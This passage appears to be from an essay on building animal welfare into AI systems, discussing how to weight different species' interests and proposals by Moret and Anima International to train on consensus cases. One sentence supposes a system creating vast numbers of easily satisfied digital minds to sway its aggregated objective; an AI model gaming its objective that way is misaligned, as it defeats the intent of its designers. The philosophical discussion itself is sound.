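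Some of the arguments depend on such a rule anyway. Critics worry that including predators would give the system violent goals. Moret answers that the wishes of potential victims would count heavily against those goals, because there would be so many of them and the wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest a being can have. This answer assumes that the system counts individuals and can compare how strongly different animals want things. Moret also worries that a system could create huge numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes, and would therefore let it consider only the wishes of beings that already exist. This worry makes sense only if more minds have more influence. Moret acknowledges that a system might accidentally give some beings' interests the wrong weight, which could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

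Perhaps the improved models could agree on an exchange rate themselves. A chicken that could reason and talk might tell the pig how bad it was to lose her run. But the pig would have to interpret her description using its own feelings, so even if they agreed on how to divide the budget, that wouldn't prove their feelings were equally strong.

In its post, Anima International discusses the weights more directly and asks "how much weight is appropriate, on which animals?" It tentatively proposes training AI systems on cases that most animal advocates agree about. For example, a purchasing program should choose higher-welfare eggs even if they cost somewhat more. Harder questions, such as how to compare pigs with shrimp, would be left to more capable future systems. Anima International also calls for urgent research on these harder questions, and admits that nobody knows whether a system trained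 on easy cases would handle difficult ones well.

People often agree about a case because the answer is the same at every exchange rate they consider plausible. Training on such cases can't teach a system which of those rates to use. In harder cases the system will still behave as if it had some rate, and that rate will depend on details of the training that nobody chose for the purpose. The designers could look for it by giving the system a series of choices in which one animal's loss gradually increases, and noting where its answer changes. This would show which rate the system uses, but not whether that rate is right.

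A more capable AI system might find biological evidence that people have missed. But if w has no true value, the system would have to choose one on ethical grounds, and its training would already have influenced that choice.
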